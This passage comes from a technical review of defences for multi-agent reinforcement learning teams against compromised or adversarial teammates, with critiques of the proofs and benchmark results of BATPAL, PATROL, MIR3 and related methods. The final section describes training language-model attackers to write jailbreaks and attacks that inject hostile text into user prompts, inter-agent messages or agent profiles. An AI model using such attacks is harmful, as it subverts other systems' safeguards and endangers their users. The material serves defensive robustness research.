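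The last column favours ROMANCE, though, because the test attackers came from the same generator as its training attackers, with a new random start, while the other teams had trained on attackers from different methods. Changing the attackers' budget of replaced moves was a somewhat harder test. In 2s3z, a battle with two stalkers and three zealots on each side, all the defended teams had trained against eight replaced moves. When the attackers replaced twelve, the ROMANCE team won 49% of games, compared with 26% for RAP and 6% for the ordinary team.

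Kazari and Dán later tested the published ROMANCE team in the same battle, against attackers that controlled one soldier for the whole episode. The team won 97% of games without an attack, 23% against the mildest attacker, and only 5% to 8% against the six others. They call the comparison unfair because ROMANCE was designed for attackers with a limited budget. Still, it shows that varying the timing and targets of attacks in ROMANCE's training gave little or no protection against attackers that fully controlled a soldier.

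### Working out who has been compromised

When a policy trains against a population of attackers, the best response to one saboteur may be wrong for another or for a healthy teammate, so a policy that responds to all of them in the same way has to compromise. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) let the agents infer during the episode whom they are dealing with. Their method, EIR-MAPPO, is named after MAPPO, a standard algorithm for cooperative teams.

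At the start of each episode, every agent gets a hidden type $\theta$: 0 if it is cooperative and 1 if an adversary controls it. At most one agent is compromised, and types don't change during the episode. Earlier robust methods, on Li and colleagues' account, look for a policy that is best on average over the prior probabilities $p(\theta)$. Li and colleagues replace the prior with what agent $i$ believes after seeing the history $H^i$:

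$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H^i)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy and $V_\theta$ the team's expected return. Agents can then cooperate closely with teammates they trust and guard against the one they suspect.

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, this method does at least as well against the worst-case adversary as relying on the prior, because the agents' beliefs converge on the truth. A short battle may end before the beliefs converge. The method also trains against only one sort of adversary, the worst case. Li and colleagues report that it beat earlier defences by large margins against several kinds of attack, including false observations and teammates that act at random.

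### Sorting attackers by the damage they do

Kazari and Dán's BATPAL (Bayesian type-partitioned adversarial learning, 2026) combines a population of adversaries with beliefs about teammates. It keeps the adversaries varied by making each one do a different amount of damage.

The trainer first trains an ordinary team, the reference team, whose return without an attack is $V_{\max}$. The worst saboteur that can take the place of a given member brings that return down to $V_{\min}$. The severity of any other attacker $\rho$ is the share of this possible damage that it does to the reference team:

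$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V(\text{reference team}, \rho)}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}.$$

Severity ranges from 0 for a harmless attacker to 1 for one that does as much harm as possible. BATPAL divides this scale into $K$ equal levels, and level $k$ contains every attacker with severity above $(k-1)/K$ and up to $k/K$. In the main experiments, $K$ is 4. For 2s3z, Kazari and Dán used $V_{\max} = 15.3$ and $V_{\min} = 4$. An attacker that cuts the reference team's return to 11 therefore has a severity of $4.3/11.3 \approx 0.38$, which puts it in level 2.

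BATPAL then trains one adversary per level to do as much harm as it can to the current defender while staying inside its level. These two requirements refer to different games. The adversary plays some episodes against the defender to find out how much damage it does, and others against the reference team to find out how severe it is. If $V_1$ is the defender's return, $V_0$ is the reference team's return, and $l$ and $h$ are the limits of the level, the adversary minimises

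$$V_1(\rho) - \lambda \log\big(V_0(\rho) - l\big) - \lambda \log\big(h - V_0(\rho)\big).$$

For level 2 in 2s3z, $l$ is 9.65 and $h$ is about 12.5. As $V_0$ approaches either limit, one of the logarithms goes to minus infinity, so the penalty grows without bound. The small constant $\lambda$ determines how early the penalty becomes significant.

Estimates of $V_0$ are noisy, so a large update can move the adversary out of its level. The practical version therefore limits how much one update can change the adversary's policy. If the adversary leaves its level anyway, the next updates ignore the defender and move the adversary back.

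The defender is a single policy with an extra input from a belief network, a recurrent network that uses what an agent has seen so far to estimate which teammate is compromised, if any, and at which level. With five agents and four levels, there are 21 possibilities, including no attack. The correct answer is available to correct the network during training but not after deployment, when the team has only the network's estimate. On 2s3z, training took 2.8 times as long as for an ordinary team, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 times for the rival defences.

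### What the regret bound covers

Kazari and Dán prove that, against any attacker in level $k$, a suitably trained policy has a regret of at most

$$\frac{k\,(V_{\max} - V_{\min})}{K}.$$

In 2s3z, the difference between $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ is 11.3. With a single level, the bound is 11.3 for every attacker, however mild. With four levels, it is about 2.8, 5.7, 8.5 or 11.3, depending on the attacker's level. The attacker in the example above could therefore leave the team at most about 5.7 below the best possible response.

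This result is weaker than it looks because its proof assumes that every agent sees the full state. The proof also applies only to a policy trained for one level and one compromised agent, whereas BATPAL trains one policy for every level and any compromised agent, and that policy must infer which case it is in.

More importantly, the undefended reference team meets the same bound. It earns 11 against the attacker in the example, and no policy can earn more than 15.3, so its regret is at most 4.3. In general, an attacker belongs to level $k$ because it reduces what the reference team earns by at most $k/K$ of the range. The bound shows that training for a known level avoids the excessive caution of a single minimax policy, which might do worse against mild attacks than no defence, but it doesn't show that the training makes a team more robust.

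A second theorem supports the claim that attackers of different severity behave differently, but the difference it guarantees is very small. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the mildest and most severe attackers in 2s3z are guaranteed to differ by a $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of about 0.006, which two attackers could meet while differing on only about one move in twenty. The case for BATPAL therefore depends on its experiments.

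### Five teams in one StarCraft battle

The table gives win rates in 2s3z, where each attacker controls one of the five soldiers. The first four adversaries come from BATPAL's own training. The next three come from training the rival defences: EIR-MAPPO, RAP (adapted to teams) and Gen-Maxmin. Gen-Maxmin, the method of Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, uses an attacker that learns faster than the defender and here acts half the time. No team trained against the last three attacks. "Known type" is a defender that has trained against the attack it faces and is told which attack it is.

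| Attack | Ordinary | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | BATPAL | Known type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| BATPAL's, level 1 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| BATPAL's, level 2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| BATPAL's, level 3 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| BATPAL's, level 4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
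| EIR-MAPPO's | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Gen-Maxmin's | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| RAP's | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| ACT | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| DYN-1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| DYN-2 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Gen-Maxmin won 64% of games against its own adversary, but only 4% against EIR-MAPPO's and 1% against RAP's. Relative to the ordinary team, its transfer ratios were 0.07 and 0.02. RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries, did better, with ratios of about 0.7 against Gen-Maxmin's adversary and 0.3 against EIR-MAPPO's. This supports Vinitsky and colleagues' case for training against populations, in a setting they didn't test.

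BATPAL had not trained against its three rivals' adversaries, but it won 38%, 50% and 51% of games against them. Across all six attacks it had not trained against, its lowest win rate was 38%, compared with 17% for RAP, 15% for EIR-MAPPO and 1% for Gen-Maxmin, even though each of those three had trained against one of the six. BATPAL's performance in episodes without attacks did not suffer.

BATPAL's advantage is that it protects against a wider range of attacks, but the other defences often still do better against the attacks they trained on. Kazari and Dán state that BATPAL "almost always outperforms" the other defences against those attacks too, but their figures show it ahead in only nine of eighteen such comparisons: seven of twelve across the four environments in the main results, and two of six across two further battles in the appendix. In 2s3z, both Gen-Maxmin and RAP beat BATPAL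 against their own adversaries. In the appendix battle with eleven marines, EIR-MAPPO and Gen-Maxmin beat BATPAL against their own adversaries, and RAP tied with it.

EIR-MAPPO won only 20% of games against its own adversary, which is surprisingly low for a method with beliefs about its teammates. Kazari and Dán used the original code and describe EIR-MAPPO as BATPAL with a single type of adversary. The gap between EIR-MAPPO and BATPAL suggests that a belief network adds little when training includes only one type of adversary.

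### How close to no regret?

The last three attacks in the table were new to every team. ACT's only objective is to minimise the team's reward. DYN-1 and DYN-2 have the added objective of avoiding detection by staying close to normal behaviour, and DYN-2 gives that objective more weight. Kazari and Dán conclude that BATPAL achieves "almost no-regret performance against various unseen attacks". They measure regret as the gap to the known-type defender.

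The claim of almost no regret holds for ACT in 2s3z, where BATPAL won 72% of games and the known-type defender won 75%. It does not hold for DYN-1, where BATPAL won 52% and the known-type defender won 83%. The ordinary team won 10% of games against DYN-1, so BATPAL achieved a little under 60% of the improvement that training against DYN-1 made possible. For DYN-2 the share was just over 60%, and RAP did slightly better than BATPAL.

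The other three environments were a StarCraft battle with ten agents, a food-gathering game, and the game with three agents and three landmarks. The last two use a normalised score instead of a win rate. In six of the twelve comparisons with the three new attacks, BATPAL came within 0.04 of the known-type defender or beat it. In the other six it fell short by 0.08 to 0.31, so the claim holds about half the time. DYN-1 produced the largest gap in every environment. BATPAL occasionally beat the known-type defender, so that defender isn't the best possible one, and true regret may be larger than these gaps.

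BATPAL also did much worse than the known-type defender against some of the attackers it had trained against. In 2s3z, the gap was 0.30 at level 1 and 0.39 at level 2, but only 0.13 at level 3 and 0.03 at level 4. Mild attackers may be harder to recognise, although the gaps didn't follow this pattern in the other environments. Gen-Maxmin and RAP both did better than BATPAL against the level 1 attacker, even though neither had trained against it.

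### Which parts of BATPAL matter

Kazari and Dán trained four altered versions of BATPAL and tested them on three attacks that none had trained against. These are the win rates in 2s3z.

| Version | No attack | ACT | DYN-1 | Gen-Maxmin's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full BATPAL | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| No belief network | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| True type instead of a belief | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
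| No limit on the size of adversary updates | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Four fixed adversaries | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In the version with four fixed adversaries, Kazari and Dán trained the adversaries beforehand with different trade-offs between damage and concealment, the same method that produced DYN-1 and DYN-2. Training against these four still gave little protection against DYN-1. The team that did so won 14% of games against it, compared with 10% for the ordinary team.

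Kazari and Dán take this as evidence for sorting attackers by severity. But BATPAL's adversaries also kept adjusting to the defender during training, while the fixed ones did not, so the experiment can't show whether the sorting or the adjusting mattered. The loss was also much smaller in the landmark game, where the team trained against fixed adversaries scored 0.59 against DYN-1 and the full version scored 0.67.

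Removing the belief network hurt performance in 2s3z, as expected. More surprisingly, giving the policy the true type instead of an estimate also lowered the score in five of the six tests with unseen attacks across the two games, all except DYN-1 in the landmark game. Kazari and Dán's explanation is that the type indicates how severe an attack is but not how the attacker behaves. During training, "soldier 3, level 2" always meant one particular adversary, so a policy given this label could learn a response tailored to that adversary. A new attacker at the same level gets the same label and the same response, which may not suit it. A policy trained on uncertain estimates had to rely less on the label.

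Without the update limit, the adversaries easily drift out of their levels and then no longer cover the intended range of severity.

The number of levels made a large difference in 2s3z and little elsewhere. With three levels, the team won 16% of games against ACT and 23% against DYN-1. With four, it won 72% and 52%, and a fifth level added only a few points. In the ten-agent battle, going from three levels to four changed both results by at most two points. The reason for this difference between the battles is unclear. Kazari and Dán give no margins of error, and an unlucky training run could account for part of the increase in 2s3z.

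### No attack on the finished team

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports an attacker trained against the finished BATPAL policy. ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2 learned against frozen teammates, but Kazari and Dán don't say which team those teammates came from. In 2s3z, the ordinary team lost every game to ACT while every defended team won some, which is consistent with ACT having been trained against the ordinary team.

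BATPAL's own adversaries come closest to an adaptive attack, because they kept learning against the defender until training ended. In three of four environments (2s3z and the food-gathering and landmark games), however, an adversary from another method did the most damage. In 2s3z, BATPAL's win rate was 0.55 against the most effective of its own adversaries but 0.38 against EIR-MAPPO's, which had learned against a different team. BATPAL's training therefore missed stronger attackers, and an attacker trained against the finished policy could probably do even more damage. In Go, retrained attackers beat defences that had seemed robust against every earlier opponent.

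BATPAL also assumes that only one agent is compromised. Kazari and Dán extended it to several by treating the compromised agents as one combined attacker, and trained a team of ten for three compromised agents. With two compromised agents under ACT, this team won 32% of games, compared with 24% for RAP and 6% for Gen-Maxmin. With three, no team won any games. Training also has to cover every possible group of compromised agents, and in a team of ten the number of groups rises from 10 with one compromised agent to 120 with three.

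## Can a policy be made robust without practising against every attack?

Training against more adversaries still means handling attacks one by one. Two other approaches avoid this. One looks for an equilibrium, where a policy has a guaranteed minimum result against any opponent, including those not seen in training. The other makes agents' actions depend less on their observations, so that a misbehaving teammate has less influence on them, and it uses no attacks in training.

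### The floor at an equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so player 1's expected return $V(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ describes the result for both. A pair of policies $(\pi^1_*, \pi^2_*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone:

$$V(\pi^1, \pi^2_*) \ \le\ V(\pi^1_*, \pi^2_*) \ \le\ V(\pi^1_*, \pi^2) \quad \text{for all } \pi^1, \pi^2.$$

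The right-hand inequality shows that a player who uses $\pi^1_*$ gets at least $V(\pi^1_*, \pi^2_*)$, whatever the opponent does. The left-hand inequality shows that no other policy can guarantee more, because an opponent who plays $\pi^2_*$ limits every policy to at most that value.

The safe policy in rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random, is an equilibrium policy. It breaks even on average against any opponent, but it doesn't exploit mistakes, so it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

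The guaranteed minimum payoff holds only against opponents who act through their own legal moves, and it can be low if the game favours the other side. If training stops at a pair of policies where the opponent could still gain $\varepsilon$ by switching policies, the guaranteed minimum is lower by $\varepsilon$.

### PATROL's search for an equilibrium

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, tried to reach an equilibrium in games that are too large to solve exactly. Their method keeps $K$ policies for each player, with $K = 2$ in the main experiments, and repeats three steps for each pair of policies:

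1. Find each policy's strongest opponent among the $K$ policies on the other side.
2. Train each policy against that opponent for a while with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Use recorded episodes to update a network that estimates player 1's return.

At the end, all the policies play each other and the trainer keeps the strongest one for each player.

The quantity to reduce is the amount that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies,

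$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \pi^2) - \min_{\pi'} V(\pi^1, \pi'),$$

which is zero only at an equilibrium. PATROL can only estimate this gap, because it looks for best replies among $K$ policies rather than among all possible ones. With two policies per player, the estimate could be close to zero while an outside opponent could still win easily. Guo and colleagues show that each round of updates reduces the gap as measured against the current strongest opponents. An update can change which opponents are strongest, however, so this step alone doesn't prove that the gap closes.

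Their main theorem states that training converges to a pair of policies for which both inequalities hold to within $\varepsilon$, the error of the estimated return. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - p$, the trainer needs

$$M \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{2}{p}$$

episodes, where $C$ is a constant, so halving the error takes four times as many. The theorem assumes a bounded learning rate and a smooth, differentiable estimate of the return. Convergence is asymptotic, meaning that the theorem gives no number of rounds after which a trainer can stop. The classical minimax theorem that Guo and colleagues start from also applies to finite games, whereas their simulated robots choose from a continuous range of movements.

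Training can also stop at a local equilibrium, where one player could still gain from a large change of policy. This happened in one of the paper's own test games. Player 1 picks a number $x$ between −50 and 50 to make

$$f(x, y) = x^3 - 9x^2 - 2x^3y^2$$

as small as possible, while player 2 picks $y$ from the same range to make it as large as possible. Guo and colleagues list $(6, 0)$ as the equilibrium and report that PATROL found it. But if player 2 stays at $y = 0$, player 1 can move from $x = 6$, where $f$ is −108, to $x = -50$, where $f$ is −147,500. Player 2's apparent floor of −108 therefore doesn't hold.

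### PATROL against retrained attackers

Guo and colleagues compared PATROL with ordinary self-play in four simulated robot games, Pong, and StarCraft II. The table gives player 1's win rate, with player 1's training method named first in each pairing. At an equilibrium, this rate should never fall from left to right.

| Game | Self-play v PATROL | PATROL v PATROL | PATROL v self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
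| You Shall Not Pass | 14% | 24% | 42% |
| Kick and Defend | 44% | 56% | 85% |
| Sumo Humans | 22% | 49% | 55% |
| Sumo Ants | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Pong | 47% | 51% | 52% |
| StarCraft II | 26% | 52% | 76% |

All six rows have the right order, although the advantage in Pong is tiny. (The Sumo Humans figures are doubtful because the paper also gives PATROL's player 2 a 72% win rate in the middle pairing, and 49% and 72% add up to more than 100%.) In the first row, You Shall Not Pass, player 1 can guarantee itself wins in only 24% of games if PATROL's two policies are at equilibrium. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't promise any particular win rate.

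They then froze the finished policies and trained new attackers against each one, so the attacks were adaptive. One type of attacker used the method of Gleave and colleagues. The other also earned a reward for making the defender act differently from how it acts without the attacker. In the robot games, each attacker trained for 30 million time steps. Both types won less often against PATROL than against self-play or two variants of it. Each type faced defenders on both sides of six games, and the difference was statistically significant in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions were both sides of Sumo Ants, where adversarial policies seldom work anyway.

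On average, no attacker did better against PATROL than the opponent from its own training, as expected at an equilibrium. Against policies from ordinary self-play, attackers trained with Gleave and colleagues' method did better than the original opponents. These results are good evidence for PATROL, and stronger than a test against fixed opponents would provide. But an attacker's failure over 30 million steps doesn't rule out a better attacker. In Go, attackers sometimes made little progress for a long time and then suddenly improved.

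The guarantee doesn't cover turn-based games, such as Go, or games between teams. Guo and colleagues suggest that their algorithm could still serve as an empirical defence in turn-based games if the trainer replaced PPO with an algorithm suited to such games.

### An attacker with partial control

A defender needs only its own equilibrium policy, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker's policy could be exploited. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore designed Gen-Maxmin to find the defender's most robust policy without requiring an equally robust attacker.

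Their attacker may control another agent for only part of the time, like a hijacker whose victim keeps regaining the controls. Let $\hat\pi$ be the agent's normal policy, $\tilde\pi$ the attacker's policy, and $q$ the probability that the attacker controls any given move. The agent then behaves according to

$$\pi_q = (1 - q)\,\hat\pi + q\,\tilde\pi.$$

With $q = 1$ this is an ordinary adversarial policy, and with $q = 0$ there is no attack. The defender looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest worst-case return, $\min_{\tilde\pi} V(\pi, \pi_q)$.

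In theory, partial control limits the damage an attacker can do. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the attacker can change the defender's return by at most $2q/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is $20{,}000\,q$. The return itself can't exceed 100, so the limit is informative only if the attacker controls fewer than one move in 200. Partial control also makes attacks harder to notice. Liu and colleagues compared two attackers with the same success rate in RoboSumo, a wrestling game between multi-legged robots. The attacker with $q = 0.2$ disturbed the usual course of the game much less than the one with full control.

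In one version of Gen-Maxmin, the attacker plays full best replies, as in the rock-paper-scissors experiment described earlier. Finding these takes too much computation in most games, so in the practical version the attacker learns much faster than the defender instead.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's worst-case return, averaged over training, comes within any chosen distance $\delta$ of the best possible. With full best replies, the required number of updates grows as $1/\delta^2$. With two learning speeds, the proof uses step sizes proportional to $\delta^4$ for the attacker and $\delta^8$ for the defender, and the number of updates grows as $1/\delta^{10}$, so halving $\delta$ takes about a thousand times as many. Real training may need far fewer updates, but the theorem guarantees little about a run of ordinary length.

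The theorem has other conditions that most practical systems don't meet:

- Policies must be tables of probabilities, as mentioned earlier, which rules out neural networks. Both players must also see the full state.
- Episodes must sometimes start in the states that matter. The proof compares how often play reaches each state with how often episodes begin there, and this ratio has to stay bounded. If the robots always start in the same pose, it may be infinite.
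- The guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from all those that the defender went through during training, whereas in practice people usually deploy the last one. Liu and colleagues expect that a known technique would extend the result to the last policy.

The experiments used RoboSumo and Kuhn poker, a card game small enough for a computer to find the exact worst-case opponent. In Kuhn poker, training with full best replies gave the lowest exploitability, and training the two sides at sufficiently different learning speeds came close. Training both at the same speed left the defender more exploitable.

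In RoboSumo, Liu and colleagues froze the finished defenders and used PPO to train attackers against them at $q = 0.3$, $0.7$ and $1$, so these attacks were adaptive too. The attackers scored lower against the defender trained at two speeds than against defenders trained at a single speed, by self-play or by fictitious play, in which a player trains against the average of its opponent's past policies. The paper shows these results in graphs, without exact win rates. The two-speed defender also did better when the attacker's share of control differed between training and testing. Later tests by Kazari and Dán suggest that this success doesn't extend to cooperative teams. In their StarCraft II tests, Gen-Maxmin almost always lost to adversaries from two other methods.

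### Clean episodes and a penalty

Neither of these methods suits a large team in which anyone might be compromised. A team of ten has 1,023 possible groups of compromised agents, if the groups can be of any size. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduced a method called MIR3, which trains on clean episodes only. It changes the reward at each step from $r_t$ to

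$$r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is what the agents have observed and done so far, $a_t$ is their next moves, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the moves depend on the history:

$$I(h; a) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a \mid h)\,\|\,p(a)\big)\big],$$

where $p(a)$ gives how often the agents choose each move on average. Suppose an agent moves left in half of all situations and right in the other half, and its observations fully determine which. Its mutual information is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If it tossed a coin instead, the mutual information would be 0. In practice, a separate network estimates an upper limit on $I$ for each agent, and the trainer subtracts the sum from the reward. This works with any standard algorithm for cooperative teams.

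A traitor influences its teammates through what they observe, so agents that respond only to the parts of their history that help with the task should be harder to mislead. The penalty also keeps the agents close to generally useful moves, such as advancing and shooting in StarCraft II.

The MIR3 paper describes the method as provably robust, which overstates what its proof shows. Let $J(\pi)$ be the clean return plus the average return under the worst attack by each possible group of compromised agents, with a bonus for randomness in the policy. The claimed bound is

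$$J(\pi) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side involves only clean episodes, so a trainer can maximise it without any attacks. But the proof drops the reward the team earns under attack, which is valid only if that reward can't be negative. A team that earns nothing under attack would still satisfy the bound. If rewards can't be negative and agents choose from a fixed list of moves, the clean return alone is already a tighter lower limit on $J$ than the clean return minus a penalty. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer MIR3 to ordinary training.

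The proof also assumes that all histories are equally likely when averaged over the possible attacks. The MIR3 researchers concede that this assumption may not hold in every environment and that the bound can be loose, so the case for MIR3 depends on its experiments.

### MIR3 against worst-case adversaries

The experiments covered six StarCraft II battles and rendezvous, a task in which ten robots have to gather in one place. For each trained team, the MIR3 researchers froze the policies and trained an adaptive adversary to minimise the team's reward by controlling one member. They repeated this for every member and five random seeds. In StarCraft II, a single member under the adversary's control made the battles unwinnable, so the researchers gave the team extra soldiers.

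With MADDPG as the underlying algorithm, MIR3 withstood these adversaries better than four rival defences in all six battles. With QMIX, it beat two of them in every battle; the researchers didn't test the other two, which depend on MADDPG's design. MIR3 also did better with two traitors, and its performance without an attack didn't suffer. The rival defences had done well against the adversaries in their own training, but the retrained adversaries beat them easily. In a four-against-three battle, an ordinary MADDPG team followed the traitor forward without shooting. The teams with rival defences that avoided this mistake stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy. The MIR3 team avoided both mistakes, but in a nine-against-eight battle even it sometimes failed to coordinate.

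The researchers then transferred the rendezvous policies, both defenders and adversaries, to ten small wheeled robots in an arena two metres square. MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward than the best competing method. The robot test was less demanding, because the adversaries had trained in simulation and didn't adapt to the real robots.

MIR3 also adds little training time. In the rendezvous task, an epoch took 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary team and 1.57 to 2.82 for the competing methods.

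These results show that a team can become robust to a compromised agent without encountering one in training. They are weaker evidence that such training is unnecessary, because of the methods MIR3 was compared with. Three of the four, M3DDPG, ROMAX and ERNIE, treat all other agents as potential adversaries, which the MIR3 researchers themselves consider too pessimistic. Only ROM-Q prepares for individual cases of compromised agents. The paper cites ROMANCE and EIR-MAPPO, which train against more realistic adversaries, but does not compare MIR3 with them. The MIR3 researchers also expect explicit training against the worst case to work better when a task has only one or a few possible threats.

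### Caution and lost coordination

Agents coordinate by reacting to each other, so a penalty on reacting could make them work together less well. The MIR3 researchers argue that the penalty removes only unnecessary reliance on others, and they report that clean performance improved slightly at some settings. The result depends on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. In the four-against-three battle with MADDPG, values up to 0.0005 helped, but at higher values the agents ignored their observations and performance collapsed with or without a traitor. Although MIR3 trains without attacks, the researchers chose $\lambda$ from an experiment that measured performance both under attack and in clean play.

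MIR3 penalises agents for using the history, whereas BATPAL's agents use it to work out which teammates have been compromised. In StarCraft II, BATPAL's agents did much worse without that ability. The two ideas are compatible if MIR3's penalty removes only misleading information, but an agent trained only on episodes without attacks has had no chance to learn which signs of a compromised teammate matter.

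Guo and colleagues found that PATROL, an equilibrium method, did better than self-play against ordinary opponents in Kick and Defend, despite the worry that preparing for the worst opponent makes a policy too cautious against others. Ready-made agents from other researchers, playing as player 1, won 12% of games against PATROL and 52% against self-play. The difference was small in Sumo Ants and Pong. PATROL's opponents grow stronger during training and try to win the game, so practice against them probably improves ordinary play too. Practice with a saboteur in a cooperative team does not have this benefit.

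No independent re-test of PATROL or MIR3 seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence is a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, whose attack hides two groups of teammates from each other. They used mutual information to choose which observations to hide and which moves to substitute. Teams trained on episodes with this attack outperformed several adversarially trained teams and ERNIE, the only penalty-based method in the comparison. They kept this advantage when all soldiers started a battle with less health, a change that no attack in their training had imitated.

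That result favours poisoned episodes over one kind of penalty, but it doesn't show how they would compare with MIR3, which had also outperformed ERNIE in the earlier study. The test was probably less demanding than MIR3's, because Lee and colleagues used different random seeds for the attacks in training and testing but don't report retraining every attack against each finished team.

Their teams also learned a kind of coordination that a penalty on reacting might discourage. In one battle, the attack drives away the medic that normally heals the soldiers. The wounded soldiers learned to follow it, get healed and return to the fight, which required them to react more to a misbehaving teammate. But training on poisoned episodes produced less robust policies when the attack could disrupt too many agents at once, and in 2s3z the best results came from limiting the smaller group to one agent.

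## Does the protection carry over in teams of language-model agents?

The StarCraft II teams in the earlier experiments learned to play from scratch, whereas a team of language-model agents starts from a model that already writes fluently and usually refuses harmful requests. The trainer gives each agent a role, such as solving a problem or checking the solution, and the agents pass text to one another until one delivers the answer.

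To make such a team resist attacks, a trainer can adjust the agents' weights, the numbers inside a model that determine what it writes, or leave the models unchanged and train the rule that decides which agents read which others' messages. The second method also works with commercial models whose weights are secret, but it only limits how far a bad message spreads and doesn't make the agents that read it any harder to fool.

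### Training the agents' weights

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the agents' weights in *AdvEvo-MARL*. They built teams of three agents from Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The attackers in training were also language models, and they wrote jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get a model to comply when it would normally refuse.

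A model without practice is bad at writing jailbreaks, and defenders learn little from attacks that never work. The method therefore begins with a warm-up for the attackers:

1. Pan and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests from public datasets and rewrote them with known jailbreak techniques.
2. A reasoning model wrote out the steps that lead from each plain request to its disguised version.
3. A language model acting as judge removed explanations that were contradictory, vague or off-topic, which left about 4,000 examples.
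4. The attackers learned to imitate these examples.

The attackers and defenders then trained together using reinforcement learning. The attackers rewrote prompts from the pool to make them more effective, while the defenders had to resist the rewritten prompts and solve maths problems. The agents did not share one set of weights, so they could develop different behaviours. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) applies the same two stages, warm-up and joint training, to a single agent that uses tools.

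Leaving out a small bonus for following the required format, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{attacker}} = -\alpha s, \qquad R_{\text{defender}} = \alpha s + \beta t,$$

where $s$ is 1 for a safe output and −1 for an unsafe one, and $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The attackers' reward depends only on the team's final output. For the defenders, Pan and colleagues also judge each agent's own response. Otherwise, an agent that wrote something harmful would still earn a reward whenever a teammate cleaned it up.

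In the first half of training, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so a safe but wrong response earns 0.5 and an unsafe but correct one earns −0.5. In the second half, the weights swap and so do these two rewards, so a defender does better by solving the problem unsafely than by staying safe and getting it wrong. Pan and colleagues made the swap to restore the emphasis on the task, but they don't report how much it reduced safety.

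The last ingredient is a shared baseline. A learning algorithm needs to know whether a reward was good or bad compared with what it could have expected. Here the comparison is with the average of the agent's own group in the same episode:

$$\hat A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} R_j,$$

where $G$ is the group of all attackers or all defenders. Suppose that all three defenders solve the problem early in training, but one of them also writes something harmful. Their rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, with an average of 0.83. The two safe agents get an advantage of 0.67 and the unsafe one gets −1.33, so training makes the safe responses more likely and the unsafe one less likely.

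Taken literally, the formula gives all three defenders an advantage of zero if they all give in to an attack or all resist it, so they learn nothing from the rewards. A lone attacker would always get an advantage of zero, and Pan and colleagues don't say how many attackers they used. They do report that training was less stable without the shared baseline. In the last 50 steps of training without it, the defenders' responses became about 13% shorter, which the researchers interpret as excessive caution.

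### How new were the test attacks?

Pan and colleagues tested their teams against three attacks. *UserHijack* inserts hostile text into the user's instructions. *AutoInject* inserts it into messages between agents. *NetSafe* picks one agent at random and writes "dark traits" into its profile, the standing description of its persona.

*UserHijack* is probably the closest to the training attacks, because both are jailbreaks delivered as prompts. Its test prompts came from three public collections, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT. Pan and colleagues don't name the public datasets behind their training prompts, so some requests may appear in both training and testing. *AutoInject* uses the same test prompts but delivers them through a teammate. *NetSafe* differs most from the training attacks, since it changes an agent's character instead of giving the team a disguised harmful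 request.

All three attacks are other researchers' established methods or simple variations on them, and none is adaptive, so the tests cover only new wording and new entry points. Pan and colleagues also don't report an attack success rate for the attackers used in training, which makes it impossible to calculate a transfer ratio.

### Safe answers from unsafe agents

The attack success rate here is the share of test cases in which the team's final response is harmful. Pan and colleagues also measured the contagion rate, the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point in the episode. A team can have low attack success and high contagion if several agents write harmful text but the last one leaves it out.

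Each team used one of three layouts. In a chain, each agent sees only the message from the agent before it. In a tree, two agents exchange messages and a third turns their discussion into the final output. In the complete layout, all three exchange messages with one another.

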